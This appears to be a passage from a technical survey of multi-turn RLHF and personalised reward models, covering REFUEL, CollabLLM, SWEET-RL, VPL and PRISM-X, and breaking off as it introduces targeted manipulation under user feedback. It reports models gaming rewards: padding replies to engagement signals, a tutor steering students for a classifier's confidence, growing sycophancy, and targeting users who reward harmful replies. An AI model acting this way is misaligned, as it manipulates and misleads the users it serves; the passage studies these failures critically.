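A rating of a finished conversation doesn't show which replies made it good or bad. Another group of experiments estimates each reply's Q-value under the model's current policy. Subtracting the average Q-value of the replies the model might have given gives the reply's advantage, measured here against the current policy instead of the best possible one. An ordinary single-turn algorithm can then train the model on these estimates.

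Nobody observes a Q-value directly, because it is an average over everything that might follow, and a recorded conversation contains only one continuation. Researchers have estimated Q-values by learning from old conversations, by training a critic (a network that predicts values) while the model interacts with someone, and by simulating what comes next.

### Values from recorded conversations

*Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2019) trained dialogue models on chats with real people. Over several months, people talked to more than 40 models on a website, which produced 14,232 pairs of a user's message and a reply. The researchers calculated rewards from the text. A model earned reward when the user wrote positive messages, typed a lot, laughed or kept chatting, and also when its own reply included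 a question or was close in meaning to the user's message.

They used Q-learning, which corrects each estimate with the estimate for the next step:

$$Q(x,a)\;\leftarrow\; r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(x',a')$$

The action $a$ is a single token, but when that token ends a reply, the next state $x'$ includes the user's response. Credit can therefore pass from a later turn to an earlier one, unlike in the usual token-level RLHF.

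Taking the maximum selects estimates that are too high by chance, and the error spreads to earlier steps. When the data are fixed, the system can't discover the mistake by trying the overrated reply. Without a safeguard, the model learned to ask a question every turn and to fill every reply to the 30-token limit, with phrases such as "where did you say to me?" A KL penalty for moving away from a pre-trained model kept the language plausible. When 90 paid participants talked to the chatbots, versions with the penalty totalled 14.0 to 14.7 points on five seven-point scales, compared with 10.6 to 11.9 without it.

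However, Jaques and colleagues mention in a footnote that their models got no better quality ratings than the pre-trained model, although they drew more of the rewarded reactions. Among the versions with the penalty, the one that drew the most reward in its best conversations had the lowest total rating. In this early case of real-time reward with real users, the trained models became more cheerful and polite but no better to talk to.

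*Zero-Shot Goal-Directed Dialogue via RL on Imagined Conversations* (Hong et al., 2023) used invented chats instead of recorded ones. *LMRL Gym* (2023) provides a shared set of multi-turn tasks, including the car sale from the MTPO experiments, and a toolkit of offline methods to compare on those tasks.

### A critic for replies, a policy for tokens

Token-level learning becomes slow in long conversations. With ten replies of 200 tokens each, the algorithm has to propagate a reward at the end back through 2,000 steps. Treating each reply as one action reduces this to ten steps, but there are far too many possible replies to search for the one with the highest value.

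Zhou, Zanette and colleagues (2024), in *ArCHer*, split the problem into two levels. A critic learns the value of whole replies, and a policy learns to write the tokens, with the critic's advantage as its reward at the end of each reply. The critic consists of two networks, $Q$ and $V$, which minimise

$$\big(Q(x_t,y_t)-r_t-\gamma V(x_{t+1})\big)^2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \big(V(x_t)-Q(x_t,y)\big)^2,\quad y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x_t)$$

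The first term needs only one recorded step at a time, so the critic can reuse all earlier interactions, including those of older versions of the policy, whereas PPO has to collect new ones after each update. The second term makes $V$ an average over replies that the current policy writes, so the method never has to find a maximum.

Zhou and colleagues report that this framework needed about a hundredth as much interaction as methods such as PPO, with models of up to 7 billion parameters. On one task, a token-level method took more than ten days to converge, while imitating successful attempts took less than a day. The reward in this framework is typically a task outcome, such as one point for buying the right item, so the results concern credit assignment more than human approval.

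### Two endings for the same conversation

A critic for a language model is usually another language model, which takes up memory and can be unstable to train. *Regressing the Relative Future* (Gao, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) introduced REFUEL, which does without a critic by simulating what each reply leads to. In each round $k$, the current policy $\pi_k$ talks to a simulated user, and the algorithm picks a turn at random. From the conversation $x$ at that point, the policy writes two replies, $y$ and $y'$, and finishes the conversation separately from each. A reward model scores the two finished conversations, $\tau$ and $\tau'$.

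By definition, $Q^{\pi_k}(x,y)$ is the average score of conversations that continue from $x$ with $y$ and then follow $\pi_k$. The score $r(\tau)$ is one random draw with that average, and $r(\tau')$ is a draw with the average $Q^{\pi_k}(x,y')$. The average of a difference is the difference of the averages, so

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(\tau)-r(\tau')\mid x,y,y'\big]=Q^{\pi_k}(x,y)-Q^{\pi_k}(x,y')$$

The difference in scores is an unbiased estimate of the difference in Q-values for the experiment's simulated user and reward model. It applies to real people only as far as the simulated user and reward model resemble them.

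Next, REFUEL connects Q-values to the policy. The best update that raises the Q-value without moving too far from $\pi_k$ is

$$\pi_{k+1}(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_k(y\mid x)\,e^{\eta Q^{\pi_k}(x,y)}}{Z(x)}$$

where $\eta$ controls the size of the step. $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one, and calculating it would mean summing over every possible reply. But it is the same for $y$ and $y'$, so it disappears if one takes logarithms and subtracts one reply's equation from the other's. Replacing the unknown difference in Q-values with the observed difference in scores gives the loss:

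$$\left(\frac{1}{\eta}\left[\ln\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_k(y\mid x)}-\ln\frac{\pi(y'\mid x)}{\pi_k(y'\mid x)}\right]-\big[r(\tau)-r(\tau')\big]\right)^2$$

The noise in the scores doesn't bias the result, because the prediction that minimises squared error is the average of the target. In the tax-form example, conversations that start with a clarifying question score 0.4 more than those that start with a guess. At $\eta=1$, the ideal update multiplies the odds of asking rather than guessing by $e^{0.4}$, or about 1.5. REFUEL also avoids the leftover terms from later states that forced Shi and colleagues to change the KL penalty in DMPO, because only the first pair of differing replies enters the formula and both answer the same $x$.

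An unbiased estimate can still be very noisy. If the scores of finished conversations have a standard deviation of 1, the difference between two of them has a standard deviation of about 1.4. Detecting a true gap of 0.4 between two replies at two standard errors would then take about 50 pairs of endings. REFUEL simulates one pair and relies on averaging over tens of thousands of conversations. Gao and colleagues show that the second score also works as a baseline, removing variation caused by anything both endings share, such as an easy opening question.

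They prove that after $K$ rounds at least one of the policies falls short of any comparison policy by at most an amount of order

$$H\sqrt{1/K}+H\sqrt{C_x\,C_y\,\epsilon}$$

where $\epsilon$ is the regression's average error. $C_x$ and $C_y$ measure how much more often the comparison policy reaches certain conversations and writes certain replies than the trained policies do. If a good strategy begins with a reply that the model almost never writes, $C_y$ is huge and the guarantee is worth little. Both terms also grow with the horizon $H$.

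Researchers can easily restart a conversation with a simulated user by feeding the same transcript back into the model. A real person would remember the first ending, so REFUEL in this form can't train on live users.

### Training on another model's conversations

REFUEL generates its own conversations partly to avoid covariate shift, a mismatch between the situations a model trains on and the ones it meets in use. Single-turn training on archived chats teaches a model to continue conversations whose earlier replies someone else wrote, but in use those replies are its own. If the model tends to leave out a step that the archived replies always included, it will face conversations unlike those it trained on, and its next reply may compound the problem.

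Gao and colleagues separated this effect from the benefit of counting later reward. The table compares REFUEL with three versions of REBEL, a single-turn method that uses the same regression loss. Each method trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. GPT-4 compared 500 test conversations with those of the starting model before this training.

| Earlier replies come from | Training covers | Average win rate over five turns | Win rate at turn 5 |
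|---|---|---|---|
| The dataset | The last turn | 51.5% | 48.4% |
| The dataset | Any turn, with later reward | 54.2% | 54.6% |
| The current model | The last turn | 54.2% | 57.8% |
| The current model (REFUEL) | Any turn, with later reward | 56.6% | 58.6% |

Each change alone adds about 2.7 points to the average, and the two together add about 5. But part of the gain that seems to come from reducing covariate shift may instead come from training on longer conversations. About 54% of the archived conversations in these runs had only one turn and 3% had five, while the simulated ones were spread evenly from one to five turns, so the models that trained on their own simulated conversations saw many more long ones.

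A second experiment used questions from existing datasets, asked in a fixed order whatever the model replied. REFUEL won 82.8% of comparisons with the starting model on Anthropic's HH dataset and 79.6% on UltraInteract, a dataset of reasoning tasks. The best alternatives won 80.2% and 73.4%. Counting later reward from archived conversations won only 34.4% on UltraInteract, so the effects of the two changes don't always add up as neatly as they do in the table. Fixing the questions removes the main reason for planning ahead, because a clarifying question can't change what the user asks next.

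### Eight billion parameters against 70 billion

According to the paper, the 8-billion-parameter model trained with REFUEL outperforms Llama 3.1 70B in long conversations. The comparison again uses win rates against the 8-billion-parameter starting model.

| Turn | REFUEL, 8B | Llama 3.1, 70B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.2% | 70.4% |
| 2 | 53.4% | 66.4% |
| 3 | 58.8% | 61.0% |
| 4 | 57.2% | 53.0% |
| 5 | 58.6% | 55.4% |
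| Average | 56.6% | 61.2% |

The larger model is better at the first three turns and on average, but the smaller one leads by 4.2 and 3.2 points at turns four and five. With 500 conversations, the standard error of such a difference is about three points if the two samples are independent, so the lead is suggestive at best. The two models were not compared directly, and in one case in the MTPO experiments, comparisons with a common opponent gave the wrong order. The simulated user was also Llama 3.1 70B, and REFUEL's model had trained with that user while the larger model had not. The trend is more convincing than the lead. As conversations get longer, the larger model's advantage shrinks and REFUEL's win rate rises slightly.

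### Averaging over short simulations

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, also simulate what follows each reply, but they stop early and repeat the simulation. Their multiturn-aware reward is the average score of several conversations that continue from the reply:

$$\mathrm{MR}(y\mid x,g)=\mathbb{E}_{\text{continuations}}\big[R^*(\text{conversation}\mid g)\big]$$

Here $g$ is the simulated user's goal, such as a finished article the user has in mind. The experiments average over three continuations of at most two more turns each. $R^*$ adds a score for achieving the goal to a language model's rating of how interactive the assistant was, then subtracts a penalty for length.

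One of their examples is a real case similar to the tax form. A user asks for a function that splits a text file into words. One reply guesses the unstated requirements wrong, and the other asks about them. A language model judging only helpfulness rates the guess higher because it looks more complete. Both replies score zero when their code is checked, since the guess is wrong and the question contains no code. When the simulation includes two more turns, the question scores much higher, because the user answers it and the assistant then writes the right function.

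The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on 500 simulated conversations for each of three tasks. They compared it with the original model, which they tested both with and without a prompt telling it to ask questions. The figures for the trained model are from the version that they used DPO to train further on its own conversations.

| Measure | Original | Prompted to ask | CollabLLM |
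|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the target article (BLEU) | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Code that passes its tests | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
| Correct answers to hard maths problems | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |
| Interactivity, articles | 46 | 62 | 92 |
| Interactivity, code | 22 | 33.7 | 52 |
| Interactivity, maths | 44 | 46 | 60 |

The paper reports an average relative improvement of 18.5% in task scores over the prompted model. The absolute gains are 1.8 BLEU points, two percentage points and four percentage points. Interactivity rose much more, but the reward included a rating of interactivity, so this mainly confirms that the training worked as intended.

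The model's tendency to ask clarifying questions, including unnecessary ones, carried over from its coding training to questions about short stories. It asked for clarification in 53% of ambiguous cases, up from 16%, and answered only 72% of clear questions directly, down from 90%.

REFUEL restarts the same conversation with two different replies, which is the kind of intervention needed to estimate a reply's causal effect. In CollabLLM, Wu and colleagues claim to estimate this effect and call earlier multi-turn methods, including REFUEL, correlational because they learn from completed conversations, which is unfair to REFUEL. The two methods differ in that REFUEL plays conversations to the end and uses a general reward model, while CollabLLM stops after two turns and scores against a known goal.

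### What people thought of it

CollabLLM is unusual in this literature because real users tested it. The researchers asked 201 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers to write a blog post, a story or a personal statement with one of the three assistants, over at least eight exchanges. Satisfaction was 17.6% higher with CollabLLM than without it. People using it spent 10.4% less time than with the original model and 15.6% less than with the prompted one, which often asked unnecessary questions. Ratings of the original model fell between the sixth and ninth turns, while those of the other two rose.

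About 57% of CollabLLM's users rated their document "very good", compared with 39% for the original model. With 60 to 70 people in each group, that difference is about two standard errors. One participant complained that the original model "just agreed with me on pretty much everything", and others said that CollabLLM made them think of new things. Another participant complained that CollabLLM asked for information they had already given.

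This is the best evidence in this group that training with a simulated user can help real users, and that even a two-turn window can improve conversations of eight turns or more. But the ratings came from people who had just spent about half an hour with the assistant, so a high rating could reflect better help or a more pleasant manner. No independent judge assessed the finished documents.

### A critic that knows the answer

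In *SWEET-RL*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2025) return to recorded conversations and give the critic information that the policy doesn't have. They considered the LMRL-Gym tasks too narrow and too light on reasoning, so they built ColBench, a benchmark in which an assistant has up to ten rounds to write a function or a web page for a simulated user. Only the user can see the target. The work is scored only at the end, using hidden unit tests for a function and a measure of similarity to the target for a web page.

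During training, the critic receives the target $g$ along with the conversation. It learns from pairs of conversations about the same task, with the loss

$$-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\sum_t A(x^+_t,y^+_t,g)-\beta\sum_t A(x^-_t,y^-_t,g)\Big)$$

where $+$ marks the conversation with the higher reward. Adding up advantages makes sense here because a conversation's total reward equals the value of its starting point, plus the advantages of the replies, plus the user's good or bad luck in what they happen to write. The starting point is the same for both conversations and cancels. The luck doesn't cancel, but it averages out over enough data.

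The policy then writes 16 possible replies at each recorded turn. The critic ranks them, and DPO trains the policy to prefer a reply from the top half to one from the bottom half. This stage needs no user. Zhou and colleagues chose this approach because live interaction with people is expensive.

| Training of Llama 3.1 8B | Functions that pass all tests |
|---|---|
| None | 22.4% |
| Imitating successful conversations | 28.2% |
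| DPO on whole conversations | 34.4% |
| SWEET-RL | 40.4% |
| SWEET-RL, critic can't see the target | 31.2% |
| SWEET-RL, critic with a separate output layer for values | 36.2% |

GPT-4o also reached 40.4%. When the critic had no access to the target, SWEET-RL did worse than plain DPO on whole conversations, which uses no critic and scored 34.4%. SWEET-RL's advantage over DPO therefore depends on the critic's access to the target. It also depends on the amount of data, because SWEET-RL did worse than DPO with 3,000 conversations.

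SWEET-RL learns from archived conversations, so it should be vulnerable to covariate shift. The researchers tested something close to this by training the 70-billion-parameter Llama on conversations by the 8-billion-parameter one. Imitation lowered the larger model's score from 35.0% to 31.9%, as expected when copying a weaker assistant. DPO raised it to 41.8% and SWEET-RL to 45.6%. Archived data from another model can therefore be useful if the model being trained learns which replies were better instead of copying them, although nobody compared this with training on the larger model's own conversations.

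### What simulated users leave out

These methods look ahead over different distances and in different company.

| Method | Horizon | Source of reward | The user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jaques and colleagues | The rest of a recorded chat, with discounting | The user's mood, laughter and engagement, and the model's questions | Real people |
| REFUEL | Up to five turns | A reward model's score for the whole conversation | Llama 3.1 70B |
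| CollabLLM | Two further turns | Task success, length and a judge's rating of interactivity | GPT-4o mini |
| SWEET-RL | Up to ten rounds | Unit tests or similarity to a target page | Llama 3.1 70B or Qwen2-VL 72B |

A short horizon saves a lot of computation. Scoring one reply at every turn of a ten-turn conversation takes 45 further turns if each reply is followed to the end of the conversation, or 135 with three samples each. Looking only two turns ahead reduces this to 17, or 51 with three samples. REFUEL instead saves computation by picking only one turn in each conversation.

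A short window also limits the error that an unrealistic simulated user can introduce. Suppose that at each turn the simulated user's message matches what a real person would have written with a probability of 90%, and that rewards lie between 0 and 1. After two turns, the estimated value of a reply can be wrong by up to $1-0.9^2=0.19$. After nine turns, it can be wrong by up to 0.61. These are worst cases, but they illustrate how simulating more turns doesn't necessarily produce better estimates. However, a two-turn window ignores any benefit that appears after the second turn. In CollabLLM's own tests on articles, windows of up to three turns generally improved results, and the researchers chose two as a compromise between performance and computation.

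Averaging more continuations doesn't correct a simulator's systematic errors, because every continuation contains them. REFUEL simulates the user by prompting a model with the conversation and having it write the user's next question. The prompt gives the user no goal, so the model has no particular reason to simulate a user who gets annoyed or gives up. CollabLLM's simulated user has a goal and instructions to be vague at first and make occasional mistakes. Wu and colleagues justify simulation by arguing that sampling several continuations from real people during training would be impractical, and their human study partly answers doubts about realism. The results in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* depended on how human-like the simulator was, which suggests that these doubts matter.

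In both CollabLLM and SWEET-RL, the reward also depends on what the particular simulated user wants, so training doesn't involve inferring which of several users is present or blending their conflicting preferences. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a real person may have only a general idea of the final product, but consider a fixed target a reasonable tradeoff for reliable simulation. A reward model doesn't have this access to a real user's goal. SWEET-RL's performance fell from 40.4% to 31.2% when its critic lacked such information, although the missing information was a piece of code rather than a personal preference.

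The fixed goal also means that the user's standards can't change. CollabLLM instructs the simulated user to keep a consistent personality. Scoring a whole conversation by the user's starting goal resembles what Carroll and colleagues call initial reward, and it gives no credit for helping writers discover halfway through that they want a different article. The judge's rating of interactivity could still reward a manner that people merely enjoy. Because these simulated users keep their goals whatever the assistant does, good results with them can't show whether the same model would change what real users want.

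## Experiments with reward models that know who is judging

A reward model for real people needs information that separates one person's standards from another's, which researchers already have for simulated users because they wrote each user's goal. Researchers have tried giving each user an identifier, inferring a hidden variable from a few of the user's past choices, and updating a model of the user during the conversation. Identifiers and past choices help only if the data records who made each choice, and most public feedback datasets don't.

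### What the data must record

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries. Each person filled in a survey about their background, values and how they wanted an AI to behave, and then held about six conversations with a selection of 21 language models. They rated up to four replies to their opening message on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", recorded as a number from 1 to 100. The best-rated model continued the conversation, with two replies to rate at each turn. The dataset links each of its 68,371 ratings to a turn, a conversation and, through a pseudonymous ID, the person's survey answers.

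PRISM's rater IDs let a reward model learn from several choices by one person. The conversation shows what that person had read when they judged, and the survey helps in guessing what a similar new user would like. The raters also wrote the prompts, so PRISM fits the case where Carroll and colleagues consider user-distinguishability fairly reasonable.

The ratings confirm that people disagree even when they ask the same thing. For example, seven religious and seven irreligious participants asked whether God exists, and across such clusters of near-identical questions, people still preferred different replies. Among the US participants, the most popular model would come first only 45% of the time against three random rivals. The slider records how strongly people feel, but Kirk and colleagues warn that its scores are harder to compare between people than rankings are. PRISM therefore doesn't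 supply the common scale needed to add up different people's rewards.

### An embedding for each user

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback*, give each known user an embedding, a learned set of numbers that they place in front of the text the language model receives. They train it with a version of DPO, in which the reward is implicit in how much training changes a reply's probability. Let $\Delta_u$ be the implicit reward of the reply user $u$ chose, minus that of the reply they rejected. The loss for each comparison is

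$$-\alpha\log\sigma(\Delta_u)-(1-\alpha)\log\sigma(\Delta_{0})$$

where $\Delta_0$ is the same difference calculated with a generic embedding. The second term gives the model a fallback for strangers. In the simplest version, a user's embedding is the generic one plus a personal offset. Another version mixes a small set of shared embeddings in different proportions for each user, so people with similar tastes help to train the same components.

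In one test, seven simulated labellers always preferred the longer of two summaries and three always preferred the shorter. The trained model wrote long summaries for the seven and empty ones for the three. Li and colleagues count this as a success, because an empty summary maximises the Bradley-Terry reward of someone who always picks the shorter text. A real person who likes short summaries would be less satisfied with an empty one. A policy can identify the user correctly and still over-optimise that user's learned reward.

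They also trained on PRISM, with GPT-4o judging in the role of the users. Their models won 62% to 66% of comparisons with ordinary DPO, although both received written descriptions of the users. This test had only 76 samples, and a tie counted as a win for both sides.

### Variational preference learning

An embedding tied to an ID can't help with someone who wasn't in the training data. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, infer what they need from a few choices instead. Their method, VPL, works as follows:

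1. The researchers take a small set $C$ of choices by one person. Each choice consists of two replies and a label for the preferred one.
2. An encoder network turns $C$ into a normal distribution $q(z\mid C)$ over a hidden variable $z$, a short list of numbers that represents the person's tastes.
3. The reward model receives a value of $z$ drawn from this distribution, together with a new prompt and reply, and outputs $r(x,y,z)$.
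4. The Bradley-Terry formula converts the difference between two such rewards into a prediction of which reply this person will choose.

Training adjusts the encoder and the reward model together to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim q(z\mid C)}\big[\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_c,z)-r(x,y_r,z)\big)\big]-\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z\mid C)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

The first term favours values of $z$ that predict the person's other choices. The second keeps them close to a fixed distribution $p(z)$. The researchers later train the policy on values drawn from $p(z)$, so the values it receives in use should be similar to those it was trained on. The method doesn't require anyone to name the types of user or label $z$. A new user answers a few questions, and the encoder computes a value of $z$ from the answers without further training.

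The learned rewards can differ greatly in size from one value of $z$ to another, because comparisons don't determine the overall level of the scores. If a simulated labeller never makes a mistake, larger gaps between scores always fit the data better, so the size of the gaps is undetermined too. A policy trained for all users at once would then concentrate on the users whose scores happened to be large.

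Poddar and colleagues solve this by replacing each score with the average probability that this person would prefer the reply to the alternatives in the data, which is a Borda count for a single user. All scores now lie between 0 and 1, which also removes a reason to influence people. In the earlier ten-step example, both actions scored 20 points higher in the influenced state, but the two states' scores are identical once converted to win probabilities. The conversion loses some information about strength of feeling. In the 70/30 illustration, it reduces one group's preference from three times as strong as the other's to about twice as strong. Because the scores are positive, training that adds them up still favours longer conversations.

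The table shows how often GPT-2 reward models predicted the simulated users' choices.

| Data | Users | Pooled reward | VPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourite pets, all comparisons | 2 | 94.9% | 100% |
| Favourite pets, only where users disagree | 2 | 63.3% | 100% |
| UltraFeedback | 2 | 49.8% | 74.8% |
| UltraFeedback | 4 | 53.5% | 61.5% |

Distributional preference learning did about as badly as the pooled model on UltraFeedback, since it predicts a range of scores but can't identify which user is judging. With Llama 2 7B and two users, VPL reached 76.4%, compared with 47.2% for the pooled model.

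The experimental setup partly explains these gaps. Each UltraFeedback user judged by a single criterion, such as helpfulness or honesty, and the researchers removed comparisons on which everyone agreed. When two users always disagree, any pooled model is wrong about one of them on every comparison, so it scores about 50%. VPL still did better than the baselines when a quarter of a user's answers were wrong, but fell to the pooled model's level when half were wrong and the answers carried no information. The language experiments tested only reward models. Poddar and colleagues trained policies only in simulated robot tasks, such as finding a user's preferred goal in a maze, where VPL performed nearly as well as a system that knew the goal.

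### Learning about the user during the conversation

In *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025) start without any record of the user. Their model of a conversation includes a hidden user type $u$ and a belief $b_t(u)$, the probability of each type after $t$ turns. In theory, Bayes' rule updates the belief after every message. For example, if there are two equally likely types and the user sends a message that one type is nine times as likely to write as the other, the probability of that type rises to 90%. In practice, a separate language model reads the conversation and estimates the probabilities.

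They add a bonus to multi-turn RLHF for each gain in the probability of the true type $u^*$:

$$b_{t+1}(u^*)-b_t(u^*)$$

A bonus for each turn's gain in accuracy directly rewards clarifying questions, which a pooled reward may not do at any horizon. The intermediate terms cancel over a conversation, so going from 50% to certainty gives a total bonus of 0.5, however long it takes. A bonus for the accuracy itself, measured above chance, would give up to 0.5 at every turn, and models trained with that bonus learned to prolong conversations.

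The bonus that Wan and colleagues use can change the objective as well as speed up learning. They cite a theorem that bonuses whose terms cancel leave the best policy unchanged, but the theorem relies on discounting to make the last term vanish in an endless process. Because a lesson ends, the final probability stays in the total. They give the bonus a weight of nine, so the teacher gets substantial extra reward for finishing with a well-identified student.

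The tests used the Education Dialogue lessons from the MTPO experiments, with simulated students who each had one of two learning styles. Gemini 1.5 Pro compared the resulting lessons with those of a teacher trained with ordinary multi-turn RLHF.

| Bonus at each turn | Wins on personalisation | Wins on conversation quality |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in accuracy | 75.3% | 40.3% |
| Gain in log accuracy | 74.0% | 57.5% |
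| Accuracy itself | 63.0% | 40.5% |

Only the version with log accuracy improved both. The baseline's reward did not depend on the student's type. The quality judge used the same instructions as the judge that produced that reward, so the quality measure favours the baseline.

Another version rewarded certainty about the student's type, even when the guess was wrong. It did best with students who liked hands-on activities and worst with those who liked stories. Wan and colleagues attribute this to "controlling behavior", in which the teacher steered the lesson to make the classifier confident that the student belonged to one type. In one example, the teacher insists on hands-on work after the student has asked for stories. Rewarding accuracy prevents this, but it requires knowing the student's true type during training, which is easy only with simulated users. The paper also describes a fitness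 adviser whose simulated clients have 20 attributes, but it reports results only for a scripted adviser, which succeeded 88% of the time.

### How many choices a user must supply

Training a separate reward model for each person takes far too much data. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, assume that everyone's reward is a weighted sum of a few shared functions:

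$$r_i(x,y)=\sum_{j=1}^{J}\lambda_{ij}\,\phi_j(x,y)$$

The functions $\phi_j$ are learned from many users' choices, and only the weights $\lambda_{ij}$ have to be estimated for a new user. This needed about 25 times less data from each user than separate models did. With questions chosen because their answers were most uncertain, 15 answers gave the same performance as more than 40 answers to random questions. The table gives win rates over non-personalised replies for simulated users.

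| Answers from the user | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward factorization | 77% | 83% | 85% |
| VPL | 78% | 80% | 80% |

A few choices from a real user seem to be useful but leave a lot of uncertainty. On Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare anonymous chatbots, *P-GenRM* (2026) reports accuracy of 59.8% with one pair per user, 64.6% with two, 72.7% with three and 72.5% with four. Its accuracy on PRISM was about 65%. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) reports beating rival methods on new users even with one choice from each.

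Real users don't supply much more than this. After keeping only contentious comparisons and users with at least five pairs, *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) found a median of 7 pairs per user in Chatbot Arena and 22 in PRISM. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) allows more, with 50 pairs for each new user in a dataset of Reddit summaries whose 40 labellers supplied about 3,750 pairs each.

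*PerSPL* (2026) supplements scarce labels with a large shared pool of unlabeled replies. Its model predicts how each user would label these replies, then trains on the predictions as well as the real labels. This may make the scores more stable, but the predictions contain no new information about the user, so training on them could reinforce an early mistake about what that user prefers.

### Personal and pooled models with real people

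Shenfeld and colleagues asked 28 volunteers to make 15 choices each, then compared personalised replies with GPT-4o's default ones. The volunteers preferred the personalised replies 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%). Because the comparison was with a default model, some of the gain could come from tastes that most of the volunteers shared, which a pooled reward could also have captured.

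In *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 530 participants from PRISM returned two years later and talked to four models side by side, without knowing which was which. Two were copies of Llama 3.1 8B trained on PRISM, one using Li and colleagues' personal-embedding method and the other using everyone's pooled choices. The other two were the original Llama and a Llama model with a written description of the user in its prompt.

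| Model | Favourite after one reply | Rating after the conversation, against the original |
|---|---|---|
| Personal embeddings | 31.8% | +5.8 points |
| Pooled training | 28.5% | +4.3 points |
| Original | 22.0% | – |
| Description in the prompt | 17.7% | −3.6 points |

On the 100-point scale, pooled training achieved about three quarters of the personal model's gain. The 1.5-point gap between the two models was statistically significant, but the difference in how often people ranked each one first after a full conversation was not. Those first choices imply that people would prefer the personal model in about 53% of direct comparisons with the pooled one. In Li and colleagues' experiments, where GPT-4o played the users, the personal model's method won 62% to 66% of comparisons, though against a different baseline and with ties counted as wins.

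One explanation from Kirk and colleagues is that people's questions already reveal something about their tastes, so a pooled model can learn to answer different questions in different styles. This partly satisfies user-distinguishability without an ID. The personal model also had few choices per person to learn from. But it kept a significant advantage over the original model after the researchers adjusted for its longer replies, while the pooled model's advantage shrank more. The poor result for prompts comes from small models that wrote shorter replies, and it may not hold for the strongest current systems.

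Both trained models became more sycophantic and more inclined to act like a friend, and people rated replies with these traits higher. A personal reward model can learn quite accurately that someone enjoys flattery.

The experiment also tested how well GPT-4o could stand in for each participant. Given the participant's profile and the real transcripts, it picked their favourite model 40% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. When it held its own conversations, this fell to 32%. The participants' own ratings and rankings agreed on a favourite 69% of the time. But GPT-4o reproduced the overall order of the four models fairly well. Simulated users can therefore be adequate for comparing methods on average and still be poor evidence that a method has captured a particular person's preferences.

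### Privacy

*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) notes that personal reward models generally rely on persistent identifiers or logs of past interactions. PRISM uses pseudonyms and forbids trying to identify people, but Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that risks remain because the conversations are sensitive. Although VPL needs no demographic details, a person's choices between replies about religion or abortion can reveal as much as a survey, and a stored $z$ is a profile even if no human can read it. The curiosity bonus needs no stored history, but it trains the model to draw personal information out of each new user. Any of these methods could also help a policy exploit the users it identifies.

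People's objections depend on how a system gets the information. In the PRISM-X survey, participants rated the acceptability of methods that ask for their preferences or judgements at 74 out of 100, and that of methods that infer preferences from sources such as chat history or psychological traits at 53. So asking a new user to compare a few pairs of replies is efficient, and people also tend to find this kind of method more acceptable.

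### Users who change

A profile can also go out of date. Kirk and colleagues showed participants the instructions for AI behaviour that the participants had written two years earlier, and 92% agreed that these still reflected their preferences. Nearly half edited them, usually only a little. This suggests that people's general principles are fairly stable, though seeing their old answers may have encouraged them to agree. The result provides little evidence about mood, or about how a person's standards shift within a conversation, both of which belong to the cognitive state $\theta$.

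The methods mostly assume that users don't change. Wan and colleagues update the belief about the user but treat the user's type as fixed. VPL could track a changing user if developers kept giving the encoder that user's recent choices. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) does something similar with ordinary conversations, conditioning on both a user's long-term history and their feedback at the current turn.

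When training covers many turns, a fixed user embedding acts much like initial reward and can lock in old opinions. Updating the profile as the user changes moves training towards real-time reward, which can give the model an incentive to change those opinions. After Bob's conversion, for example, an accurate encoder would use his latest choices to produce a profile that favors more conspiracy theories.

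### Many users and many turns

| Work | Users | What training adds up over |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Up to 1,500 real people | One reply |
| Shenfeld and colleagues | Simulated users, then 28 volunteers | One reply |
| Poddar and colleagues | Simulated users | Many steps in some robot tasks, no policy training for language |
| Wan and colleagues | Simulated students of two types | A whole lesson |

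*RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (2024) covers both multi-step rewards and differences between users in theory. It gives each person a reward for a whole sequence of questions and answers by combining a shared description of the sequence with that person's own weights. In experiments, VPL handles different users over many steps, but only for simulated robots. Wan and colleagues come closest with language, but only their bonus depends on the student, and the main reward is the same for everyone.

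Combining PRISM's kind of data with multi-turn training would require simulating how each user would answer the model's new replies. GPT-4o did this poorly in PRISM-X. When real users became more sycophantic, the model tended to become more sycophantic at the next turn, but when simulated users did, it became less so. Training over many turns with these simulated users would therefore teach the policy the reverse of the feedback loop that occurs with real users.

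## Experiments in which short-sighted feedback is gamed

A policy that can tell users apart can help each of them better, but it can also find and target the users who reward harmful replies. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) reports this targeting with simulated users, in conversations of only one or two turns.

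### Training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down

Chatbot companies get free feedback whenever users click thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and some train on it, as OpenAI did in the GPT-4o update it withdrew in April 2025. A click rates one reply without comparing it to another, so methods that need pairs don't apply directly. Williams and colleagues used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which Ethayarajh and colleagues introduced in 2024 for such unpaired labels. Leaving out optional weights, its loss is

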